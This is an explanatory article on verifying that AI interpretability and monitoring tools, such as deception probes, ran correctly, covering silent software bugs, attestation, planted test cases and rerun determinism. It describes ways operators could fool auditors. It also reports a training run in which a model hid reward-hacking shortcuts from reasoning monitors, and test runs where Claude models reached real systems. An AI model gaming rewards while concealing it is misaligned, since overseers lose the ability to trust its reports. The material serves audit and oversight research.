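# Verifying that an AI interpretability tool ran correctly

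## What it means for an inspection tool to have run correctly

Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a neural network to learn what the network is doing. A language model splits text into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which changes them. An activation is the list the model computes for a given token at a given layer. An inspection tool is any software that reads or alters a model's internal values to learn about the model. An inspection run is one execution of that software on a given model and set of inputs.

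The inspection tool that needs the least extra computation is the probe, a small classifier that scores activations the model already computes for some property, such as deception. Probes began as a research instrument, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes their move into deployed products, where they monitor for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that the company now runs on the public version of its Gemini model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more ambitious tool. It is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, which people can often interpret one at a time. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks SAEs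 among the most promising techniques for outside evaluators.

Execution integrity means that the stated code ran on the stated model and inputs and produced the reported result. The people who use that result to release a model, block a user or sign off an audit rarely watched the run, and they cannot tell from the result itself whether the run had execution integrity.

### From the weights to the report

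Suppose an auditor asks an AI company to run a deception probe on 371 dialogues, and the company replies that the probe flagged none of them. To produce that reply, the company first loads the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An inference engine (software, such as vLLM, that runs a model on hardware) feeds the dialogues through the model. A hook, which is code attached to the engine, copies out an activation at the chosen layer and token. The probe turns that activation into a score, and other code compares the score with a threshold and logs the result. Someone then counts the flags in the log and reports the total to the auditor.

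The arithmetic in the middle is simple. A linear probe computes

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights that the probe learned in training, and b is a constant, the bias. The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe also combine the scores of many tokens and squeeze the total into a range from 0 to 1, but the logic is the same. Real activations have thousands of entries. Take three, with w = (1, −0.5, 2), b = −1 and a threshold of 1, so that the probe flags any dialogue that scores above 1. For one of the 371 dialogues the right activation is h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), and

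s = (1)(0.8) + (−0.5)(−1.2) + (2)(0.5) − 1 = 1.4

The probe flags the dialogue. Now suppose that the hook had copied an activation from somebody else's request, h = (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). Then

s = (1)(0.1) + (−0.5)(0.4) + (2)(0.2) − 1 = −0.7

and the dialogue passes. Nothing about −0.7 would make an engineer look twice. It is the correct score of a genuine activation, and the only thing wrong with it is that the activation came from the wrong conversation.

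Serving software makes it easy to read activations from the wrong request. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library for running probes on live traffic, and much of the library's work is tracking which activations belong to which request. To use its chips well, an engine such as vLLM processes many users' requests at once and stacks their tokens as rows of a single table. Requests join and leave at any moment, and the engine splits long prompts across several steps, so the row that belongs to a given request changes from step to step. Suppose request A fills rows 0 to 3 in one step and request B fills row 4. In the next step, A fills rows 0 to 4 and B fills row 5. A hook that still reads row 4 for B will copy one of A's activations. The library recomputes the mapping from requests to rows at every step, using the engine's scheduling data, and stops with an error if it finds a request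 it has no record of.

Other stages also fail silently. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, a layer returns two tables, and the activation that most probes read is their sum. A naive hook takes only the first table, and the resulting error is about as large as the value itself. If the engine replays a recorded sequence of chip operations (a CUDA graph) to save time, hooks written in Python do not fire at all. Slow probes also miss activations. When Khatri attached one that needed 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice the time the model took to produce a token, it scored 479 of 1,008 activations under one setting and 503 under another, and the library discarded the rest. The library counts every discarded activation, but users who don't check the count won't know that any are missing. Its logs record the shape of each activation but not its contents, so an auditor could not later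 recompute the 1.4 from them.

A probe can give the wrong result even when the activation is correct. If the threshold is set to 1.5, the dialogue that scored 1.4 is not flagged. If b is −2, the same dialogue scores 0.4 and is not flagged either. The auditor can receive the same reply, "none flagged", after any of these faults or if the probe never ran.

*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a defect in language models in which later tokens leak into the model's handling of earlier ones. The test runs two inputs that differ only in their last token and compares the activations at every earlier position. In a sound model, the difference is exactly zero. Three models from the Falcon-H1 family scored exactly zero at every layer. The team then planted 24 faults, one at a time, in each model, and the test found none of them. As loaded on that machine,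 the models gave the same outputs whatever the input, although those outputs had a normal range and looked like those of a working model. The team would have included the three clean results in the published table if it had not checked that the test could detect a fault in those same copies. An auditor told "none flagged" cannot know, without a similar check, whether the tool could have detected a fault.

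### Validity, execution and reporting

A result of "none flagged" can be misleading in three separate ways, and checking for one does little to detect the other two.

The method may not measure what it claims to measure. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a monitor could predict when an AI agent would obey planted instructions in text it had just read. The monitor ranked attempts well, scoring a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time (AUROC 0.922). But an alarm needs a fixed threshold, and at the one Gao had set in advance to hold false alarms to 5%, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and so labels the evidence insufficient, but the example still shows that a correctly executed run can produce a useless zero. Kramár and colleagues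 found a milder version of this problem when probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones.

A sound method can also be executed incorrectly, as when the hook reads row 4. A correct run doesn't have to match every digit across machines. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that, on a fixed input, the small numerical differences between hardware settings do not harm probes. The gap between 1.4 and −0.7 is not that kind of difference.

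Finally, the company may run a good probe properly, see three flags and report none. The number in its covering letter could be checked against a record made during the run, provided nobody could alter that record. No record of the computation can show whether the letter overstates what a clean result means, which is a matter of honesty and judgment. Execution integrity covers whether the tool ran as claimed and the parts of reporting that can be checked against such a record, but not whether the probe detects deception.

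### Who or what can break a run

Most of the failures described so far are accidents, such as the wrong row, the full queue, and the model that loaded badly. Software bugs can happen without anyone wanting a wrong answer, and no one has a motive to hide them.

Tlaie and Farrell rank the threats to a remote evaluation by how capable the party behind them has to be and how much intent they require. A secret access key posted publicly by mistake ranks lowest on both scales. An evaluator who leaves login details in an unsecured repository ranks slightly higher on intent. A rogue contractor needs few resources but a strong motive. A state espionage programme, which might break in to steal the weights or manipulate the evaluation, ranks highest on both.

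The model's operator can interfere with an inspection without breaking into anything. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a way to check which model a coding service is selling, notes that the provider controls the weights, the sampling settings, the hidden instructions and the numerical format. A dishonest provider can serve a substitute in every session or only some, and can adapt to the auditor. In the running example, the company could run the 371 dialogues through a related but better-behaved model instead of the one the auditor asked about, and every later stage would still work correctly.

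The evidence needed depends on whether the operator might be careless or dishonest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and observes that audits at the lower two can catch errors but are much less likely to catch fraud. Similarly, *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a logging system that makes later tampering with its records evident, but it assumes that the logging runs as designed and does not cover an operator who switches it off before a record exists.

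The two remaining sources are the hardware maker and the inspected model itself. The maker could ship a chip with a flaw or a deliberate back door, which would affect every program run on that chip. The model could interfere if it can act on the systems around it and has some tendency to do so.

### Why outside auditors have it worst

An engineer inside the company who distrusts the zero can reload the weights and repeat the run, but an outside auditor usually cannot, because the company will not hand over the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals, such as some activations. White-box access opens up everything, including the ability to retrain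 the model. Outsiders often get only black-box access, along with information about the model that they cannot verify. Companies have good reason to limit access, because a leak of the weights would give away the product, and even partial access can help a rival work out a model's architecture.

A common compromise is structured access, in which the auditor sends the tool to the company or calls it through an interface, and the company runs it on its own machines and returns the results. Tlaie and Farrell describe a strong form in which the evaluator can run any process on the model without copying its parameters. This is a large improvement for interpretability, since an auditor limited to queries and outputs could not run a probe. But it also creates a verification problem, because the company under audit produces the activations and scores that the auditor receives. Tlaie and Farrell note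 that it is hard to confirm remotely even that the tested model is the one originally provided.

Giving an auditor more access does not by itself make the evidence more trustworthy. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) separates how much an auditor sees from whether someone could have fabricated it, and grades the evidence by the strongest adversary it would survive. The lowest grade is an AI agent's own account of what it did. The second is logs that the provider controls, which the provider could alter but the agent could not. The third is records that nobody can change unnoticed after their creation, and the highest is records that nobody could have faked even beforehand. A company that opens all its activations to an auditor, with no proof of where they came from, has given white-box access but only second-lowest-grade evidence. The low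 grade is appropriate because thousands of numbers are no harder to invent than one.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing audits at the lowest of their four levels, where auditors largely take a company's statements at face value.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most proposals for improving on this use a few cryptographic techniques. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that anyone can compute with a public algorithm. Changing one comma in the 371 dialogues changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. The holder of a private key can produce a digital signature for a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly that data.

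A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes data in advance. The company could publish a hash of the probe's w, b and threshold before it sees the dialogues, and reveal the values afterwards. The auditor then hashes the revealed values and checks that the result matches the published hash. If the company committed to a threshold of 1, it can't later raise it to 1.5 so that the dialogue that scored 1.4 falls below it. If the hidden data could take only a few values, an outsider could hash each one and find the match, so the committing party adds a long random string to the data before hashing it.

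*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) shows how such pieces fit together in a proposed system where an AI scores grant applications inside a protected area of a processor. The processor signs a statement of which software it loaded, known as an attestation, and an outsider with the resulting record can check five things:

| Item in the record | What an outsider can check with it |
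|---|---|
| Signature | The statement traces back to genuine hardware |
| Measurement (a hash of the loaded software and settings) | The approved model, scoring rules and prompt were in place |
| Hash of the output | Nobody edited the result afterwards |
| Hash of the input | The system scored the file that the applicant submitted |
| Timestamp | The record is older than any dispute about it |

In the running example, such a record would help considerably to detect a company swapping the model, editing the dialogues or deleting a flag. It would not detect the error behind the −0.7 score. If the approved hook contains the row error, the measurement and the output hash still match, and the processor puts a valid signature on the wrong score.

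A hash also doesn't show whether a reading is complete, because it can be correct for a reading that captured only part of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider that examined its own register of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings of them might be partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the size at which the instrument stopped.

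### The regress

Every check mentioned so far runs on equipment that someone could also check. An auditor who repeats the 371 dialogues on a second machine trusts that machine's engine, hook and chips. An auditor who relies on a signature trusts the software that verifies it and the hardware that protects the key. Adding a check on any of these means trusting the equipment that runs the new check.

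This matters in practice even when nobody is cheating. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation settings alter the ranking of models, accepts that "a protocol that audits evaluation must itself be verifiable", and reports a bug in the part of its own machinery that reads model outputs. The bug was found when the audit's records failed to reconcile. Because the raw predictions still existed, the audit could run again on them. The reconciliation procedure that caught the bug could also have had a bug.

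Each check on a tool could itself be checked, so in practice people stop at some point and assume that the remaining parts work. In the better proposals, they say which parts. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the attestation hardware is sound, and that the outside witness who keeps a copy of the records is too. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels. At the third, auditors assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such an audit would miss compromised monitoring or a compromised supply of chips. The fourth level drops that assumption and involves attacking the verification equipment itself and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. They judged this level infeasible in January 2026, and even there they leave open the possibility of an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

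## Tests against known answers and reference software

Someone who already knows what an inspection tool should report on a given input can run the tool on that input and compare its output with the known answer. This needs no cryptography or special hardware. Researchers have described faults that such tests caught, and a few that the tests nearly missed. Many of these faults had produced results that looked normal.

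### Faults that produced believable results

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies why AI agents ask needless questions. An agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam would often ask which draft the user meant, even when its workspace held only one such draft. The team trained probes to predict this mistake from activations, then altered the activations to see whether the agent would act instead. They list five bugs in their harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and records what it does.

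One bug was that the code for loading OLMo-3, an open model, left an attention weight unfilled. Attention is the step in which a token's activation takes in information from earlier tokens, and without that weight, the last token's activation was the same for every prompt. A probe would still have received a list of numbers of the usual length and returned a score. The harness exposed the bug by comparing last-token activations from different prompts, which were identical to the last bit. The team had at first excluded OLMo-3, but it became one of the five model families they studied once they loaded it through Hugging Face's Transformers, an open-source library that many researchers use as the standard implementation of a model.

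Another bug made the team's method look better. The harness read past the marker that ends a turn, so it added the next speaker's label to the answer, and "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user". This made the unmodified model look worse than it was, and every modified version look better by comparison. The team found the bug by running the unmodified model through the evaluation and comparing its behavior with their earlier recordings of the same model. They disclose that when they audited the bug, they knew it had favored their method.

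The bug that came closest to escaping detection involved an SAE. The software that captured activations also preprocessed the model's weights, which changed the activation values. The team passed these values to an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on unprocessed activations. The number of active features looked normal, but the reconstruction error, which is the gap between the original activation and the one rebuilt from the SAE's features, was 8.65. That prompted an audit, which found the mismatch. After the fix, the error was still 8.58. It was large either way because the measure divided by the variation between prompts, and the study deliberately used pairs of nearly identical prompts. Zavattari and colleagues credit reading, not the automatic check, with catching the bug. They never measured how it had affected later results.

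One of the remaining two bugs left a model on the wrong processor, and the other filled up the chip's memory. Both stopped the program with an error, so neither could have led to a wrong conclusion.

A tool can also break when software it depends on changes. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that gives researchers one way to read activations from many kinds of model. The paper reports that version 4.54 of Transformers changed what the layers of Qwen and Llama models return, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Earlier versions returned a tuple, an ordered group of items, with the activations first. The new version returned only the activations. An old hook that asks for the first item therefore gets the activations of the first prompt in the batch instead of all the prompts, and Python raises no error.

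### Silent errors in inference engines

Faults in the engine underneath the tool are common enough to survey. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected silent errors, meaning cases where output quality falls without a crash or warning, from two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang. They searched the projects' public bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", then read the candidates and discarded irrelevant ones. This left 90 errors, of which developers had already resolved 70. The team studied those 70 and sorted their causes into four groups:

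| Cause | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 30.6% | Logic in the engine itself, such as its handling of recorded chip operations |
| Model implementation | 25.5% | The engine defines or configures a particular model incorrectly |
| Kernels | 24.5% | A low-level program for one operation, such as attention, has a bug |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors build up although the logic is correct |

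One vLLM bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%. Some layers of Gemma 3 use a sliding window, which limits each token to recent text, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. When asked to total a sandwich order, the model answered $29 under Transformers and $100 under the faulty vLLM, with fluent working in both cases. Developers spent months pursuing the wrong explanation. A probe attached to vLLM could have read the activations perfectly, but those activations would have differed from those of the model Google trained.

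These shares cover errors that someone noticed in a model's text. If a fault corrupts only the copy of an activation that goes to a probe, the text stays the same and no user has reason to report it. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how often inspection tools fail.

### Which activations belong to which request

The mix-up described earlier, in which a hook copies an activation from another user's conversation, is an invisible fault of this kind. To avoid it, Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plugin published in a UK government code repository, must work out which rows of vLLM's shared table belong to each request. It reads two lists that the engine keeps for each step: the row at which each request starts, and the requests' identifiers in the same order. Suppose request A has five rows and request B has one. The boundaries are 0, 5 and 6 and the identifiers are A and B, so the plugin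 assigns rows 0 to 4 to A and row 5 to B.

If the two lists fell out of order, the error might show up in the sizes, because A would receive one row instead of five. But once both requests are generating replies, each typically contributes one row per step. The boundaries are then 0, 1 and 2, and swapping A and B doesn't change the sizes.

Little else would reveal the swap. Copying activations does not change the replies, so users would see nothing odd. The total number of flags can also be right. If A should score 1.4 and B −0.7, the log still contains both scores, but the flag is on B's conversation. A company that only counts flags would not notice the error, and one that blocks flagged users would block the wrong person. The plugin can also steer a model by changing its activations, in which case the same error would alter another user's reply.

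One way to test for this is to send a request alone, save its activations, and then send it again in a batch with many other requests. The two sets of activations should match, apart from small numerical differences that can appear even when the tool works correctly. Sending the request alone both times would not reveal the problem, because there would be no other rows to confuse it with.

### Comparison with a reference implementation

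Fast engines are complicated, but a slower and simpler implementation of the same model often exists. Developers compared the engine with another framework in about half of the bugs that Gu and colleagues studied. Ekka, the team's diagnostic system, automates this comparison. It runs the same prompts through both implementations and uses an AI agent to work out which components correspond. That takes some work because, for example, vLLM merges three attention computations that Transformers keeps separate. The agent then writes code to line up the activations, and Ekka computes an error ratio for each component:

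R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the output of the engine under test, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures the error from rounding alone, so R should be close to 1 if the engine is sound.

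If the activation in the running example has a full-precision value of (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) and the low-precision reference gives (0.803, −1.196, 0.5), the reference's error is 0.005. An engine that gives (0.8, −1.206, 0.5) has an error of 0.006, so R is 1.2. An engine that gives (0.8, −1.2, 0.53) has an error of 0.03, so R is 6. That ratio would reveal that something was wrong, even though the probe's score would move only from 1.4 to 1.46 and the dialogue would still be flagged.

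Ekka treats a ratio above 1.5 as suspicious and looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high. In the measured cases, 99% of working components had ratios below 1.41, while faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094. On 17 reproduced bugs, Ekka's list of three candidates included the faulty component 80% of the time on a single attempt and 88% of the time within five attempts, at about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four unresolved errors, and the developers confirmed all four.

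Ekka performed well on the 17 bugs, but they were favorable cases because the team chose errors in model code and kernels that it could reproduce on its own hardware. Ekka is less suited to faults in how an engine coordinates simultaneous requests, such as row mix-ups, because they may leave no stable difference to trace. It is a poor fit for corrupted hardware for the same reason. The coordination faults belong to the largest group in the team's survey.

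Interpretability software can be compared in the same way. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the engine behind Neuronpedia, a website where people explore the internals of language models. The engine can read or change a model's values at 34 kinds of location. Lin validated it on more than 50 models by comparing its outputs with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines, and published the scripts so that others can repeat the comparisons. He also found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped to fix them. The announcement doesn't describe those errors, so it is unclear how serious they were, but researchers were presumably using the engines at the time.

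If two implementations disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence if the two share code. Since interp-engine runs on vLLM by default, a match with Transformers is stronger evidence that it is correct than a match with another tool built on vLLM.

The comparison should also cover the model with the hook attached, because a hook can change the computation it observes. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, compared a small Qwen model's output with and without hooks. Most hook placements left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on two of the inputs to attention changed it slightly at 16-bit precision, but not at 32-bit. The value lost some precision because the hook made the chip write it out instead of carrying it straight into the next operation. An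 auditor who expects an exact match with the unhooked model could mistake this difference for a fault.

### Known answers, canaries and planted positives

A full comparison with a reference is too slow to repeat for every request. Faster tests can run each time the tool starts, or while it handles requests.

A known-answer test runs the tool on a stored input and compares the output with a stored correct result. If the correct score for a dialogue is 1.4 and the tool returns −0.7, there is an error somewhere between the weights and the log. The test does not locate the error, but it covers the whole chain, including the bias and the threshold. It has to run under the same conditions as the real work, because a dialogue processed alone cannot pick up the activation of another dialogue in its batch.

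Some checks require knowing only a property that every correct result must have. When Dumas's library loads a model, it checks that the tables have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities add up to 1, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping a layer does not let information flow backward from later tokens. These checks caught the change in Transformers on the day it appeared. Dumas calls them sanity checks and does not claim they guarantee correctness. For example, they would not detect an activation taken from the wrong conversation.

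A canary is a check designed to fail visibly when a particular thing breaks. The canary that exposed the OLMo-3 bug checks that different prompts give different activations, and Zavattari and colleagues now run probes on a model only after it passes. The Falcon-H1 models described earlier would also have failed, because they gave the same outputs whatever the input. The team also runs the reverse test, on paired prompts that begin with the same words. Activations over those words must be identical, so a probe that can tell the pair apart there indicates a bug. They also train probes on shuffled labels. These probes should do no better than chance, and if one does, information about the answers is leaking into the test.

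Other tests use a special case in which a complicated method must give the same result as a simple one. The logit lens takes an activation h from the middle of a model and applies the model's final step to it, to see which word the model would predict at that point. The Jacobian lens first multiplies h by a matrix J, which estimates how the later layers would transform it. If J is the identity matrix, then Jh = h and the two lenses must give identical output, so any difference is a bug. This test covers all the code around J but not the calculation of J, which needs a separate check, such as changing an activation slightly and comparing the model's response with the response calculated from J. Similarly, steering a model with a strength of zero should leave its output unchanged.

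Planted positives are cases the tool should flag, mixed in with the real ones. Suppose the auditor takes ten dialogues that the probe reliably flags and adds them to the 371. If the company still reports no flags, the tool did not work. If the company reports exactly those ten, the auditor has more reason to believe the others were clean.

How much more depends on the size of the fault. If a fault makes the tool miss each dialogue independently with probability q, the chance that it still flags all k planted cases is

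(1 − q)^k

A queue that discards half of the dialogues would let all ten planted dialogues through about once in a thousand tries. A fault that affects 1% of dialogues would let all ten through 90% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 planted dialogues to have a 95% chance of catching it. Planted positives are therefore a good way to detect a badly broken tool but often miss one that fails occasionally.

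### Calibrating an instrument before using it

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) collects six measurement failures from one research program on how four open language models refuse harmful requests and represent moral ideas. Much of the program concerned directions, which are lists of weights, like a probe's w, that pick out some property in an activation.

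| What the measurement first suggested | What exposed the problem | What the check established |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content is absent at the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse | Known moral directions scored below random ones | The method cannot detect moral content at that token |
| One outsized number distorts all readings of Llama | A check at the deciding token itself | The readings there were clean |
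| No direction in Qwen stands out from random ones | Random directions scored 0.92 out of a possible 1 | The comparison works after rescaling, with some exceptions |
| The parts of OLMo-3 write 3.05 times the refusal signal that the whole model does | The ratio should be 1 | 0.9999 after a correction |
| Reasoning can push GPT-OSS toward refusing but never away from it | A result of 0 out of 7 with an error range of zero width | Stronger prompts reversed 6 of 10 refusals |
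| Llama's refusals lock in one direction (a score of +0.82) | The effect looked different at earlier layers | −0.28 at a comparable layer |

The ratio of 3.05 came from a coding error. The program had split the model's refusal signal into the contributions of its parts, added them up, and divided the sum by the signal actually present. OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the activation, but the code skipped that step. The 3.05 passed an automatic check that required only a ratio of at least 0.90, because the check's designer had considered missing contributions but not inflated ones. The check now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

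The failure at OLMo-3's deciding token is the most relevant to a report of "none flagged". The method measured how much of a given direction lay within a set of moral directions. Before trusting a low score, Reblitz-Richardson tried the method on directions known to be moral. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the cutoff of 0.557 that 95% of random directions also fell below. Because the method did not distinguish known moral directions from random ones, a low score could not show that moral content was absent.

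Most of these failures are problems of validity, because the code did what its author intended but the measurement was still misleading. A positive control, a case known to contain the thing being measured, can catch both validity problems and coding errors. But when a control fails, somebody still has to work out whether the problem is in the code or the method.

The evidence for the whole approach is limited because it comes from one program, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models. The paper can describe only failures that somebody caught, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it gives no estimate of how many were missed. At least one was missed for a while. An earlier paper from the same program had reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times more fragile than early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the scale of the activations. Somebody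 found the error by rereading the published results. Like the SAE bug, it was caught by reading after automatic checks had missed it, and the paper does not claim that its calibration checks would have caught it.

### Faults in the surrounding pipeline

Correct code can still run in the wrong environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Trying to reach an outside address before each run could have exposed the problem, because the attempt should have failed. Finding the affected runs afterwards was harder. Anthropic's first disclosure, in July, covered 141,006 runs and identified three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident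 was found in August.

Training can also make a monitor's evidence misleading. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task properly. The passage describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run used as a reference, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was hidden from the training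 process.

### When the operator knows the test

All of these tests rely on whoever runs the tool wanting it to work. If the company under audit wants to report zero flags and can recognize the ten planted dialogues, it could run the probe on those ten, return the correct scores, and make up a low score for each of the other 371. The formula for planted positives would then no longer apply, because it holds only if the planted cases are as likely to be missed as any other.

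Keeping the planted cases secret helps, but the company sees every input and can use a capable language model to look for unusual ones. An auditor can make the planted cases harder to spot by drawing them from the same source as the real dialogues, though dialogues that reliably trigger a deception probe may be inherently unusual. Published validation suites have the same weakness. Anyone can rerun the comparisons for interp-engine to catch mistakes, but can also learn exactly which comparisons a doctored version would have to pass.

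If the company knows when the tests will take place, it can cheat without having to recognize them. It can load the right model and probe in the morning, pass every known-answer test and canary, and switch to a better-behaved model in the afternoon. The morning's results would be genuine, but they would not show which model processed the auditor's dialogues.

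## Rerunning an inspection and comparing the results

An auditor who suspects such a switch can have some of the 371 dialogues rerun on trusted equipment and compare the new scores with the reported ones. Scores often differ slightly even when both runs were done honestly, so the auditor can't demand an exact match and has to know how large such differences can be.

### Why two honest runs differ

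Many language models store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. A chip that adds 1 to 256 therefore rounds the result, 257, back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same effect. If it adds the two 1s first, nothing is lost:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips usually keep running totals at higher precision than this, which shrinks the discrepancy but doesn't remove it.

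Each layer of a model adds up thousands of products, in an order that depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in results to batch size, the number of requests the engine processes together. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each of the chip's cores whole sums to compute. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. The lab found that the same batch gives the same result every time, down to the last bit, contrary to the common explanation that results vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. A user's results vary because other people's requests keep changing the batch.

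The kernels and chips used can also affect whether a rerun gives the same results. Two kernels for the same operation can group the additions differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs (the chips that run most language models) can significantly change a model's responses.

A tiny difference in an activation can move a probe's score across its threshold. Suppose the probe from the running example, with w = (1, −0.5, 2), b = −1 and a threshold of 1, reads a dialogue whose activation is (0.6, −0.8, 0.5). The score is exactly 1, so the probe does not flag the dialogue. The next number above 0.5 in bfloat16 is about 0.504. If the last entry rounds to that instead, the score is about 1.008 and the probe flags the dialogue. Two honestly performed runs can therefore report different numbers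 of flags.

The differences grow when the model writes text during the run. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its most likely token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A probe would read activations from different texts after that point, so comparing scores token by token would make little sense. An auditor can avoid this by saving the text from the first run and feeding it to the model in the second.

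### Making the results identical

Engineers can also write kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies to the Feynman question. In a separate speed test, a job took 42 seconds with the kernels, compared with 26 under vLLM's default settings. Both vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on the lab's work.

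These modes do not control everything that varies. An engine may also split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied these conditions and checked whether the model's outputs matched to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic setups matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed at least some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's deterministic mode matched in none of the 90 tests that varied the chunk size.

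Vosti, the team's own engine, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also has computer-checked proofs that scheduling and stored work cannot change a request's output, provided the compiler, the chip and a few other components behave as assumed. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than either engine's default. It runs on a single GPU, and its guarantee does not cover a rerun on a different type of chip.

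Estimates of how much determinism slows inference vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed a deterministic answer forced the ten others in its batch through slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels and controls the shape of each batch instead, which gave 15% to 324% more output than fully batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, using custom kernels and a fixed software setup. These differences matter a great deal to a company that runs a probe on all its live traffic, but even the largest slowdown is acceptable for an audit of 371 dialogues.

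### Hardware and software that compute wrongly

Some differences between runs are real errors. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without a crash or warning. The cause is often a manufacturing defect that affects only certain operations or appears only at certain temperatures. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), a study of more than a million processors at Alibaba, found the problem in about 3.6 of every 10,000. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. Those are only the cases that engineers noticed. An attacker can also sometimes cause memory errors deliberately.

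Rerunning the work on a second chip is a good way to detect an accidental error of this kind, since two chips are unlikely to have the same defect. Rerunning it on the same chip is less reliable, because the defect may produce the same wrong answer again.

Software faults can be just as hard to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse. The company serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimizations. The first bug began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 sent more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, a month after the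 bug appeared.

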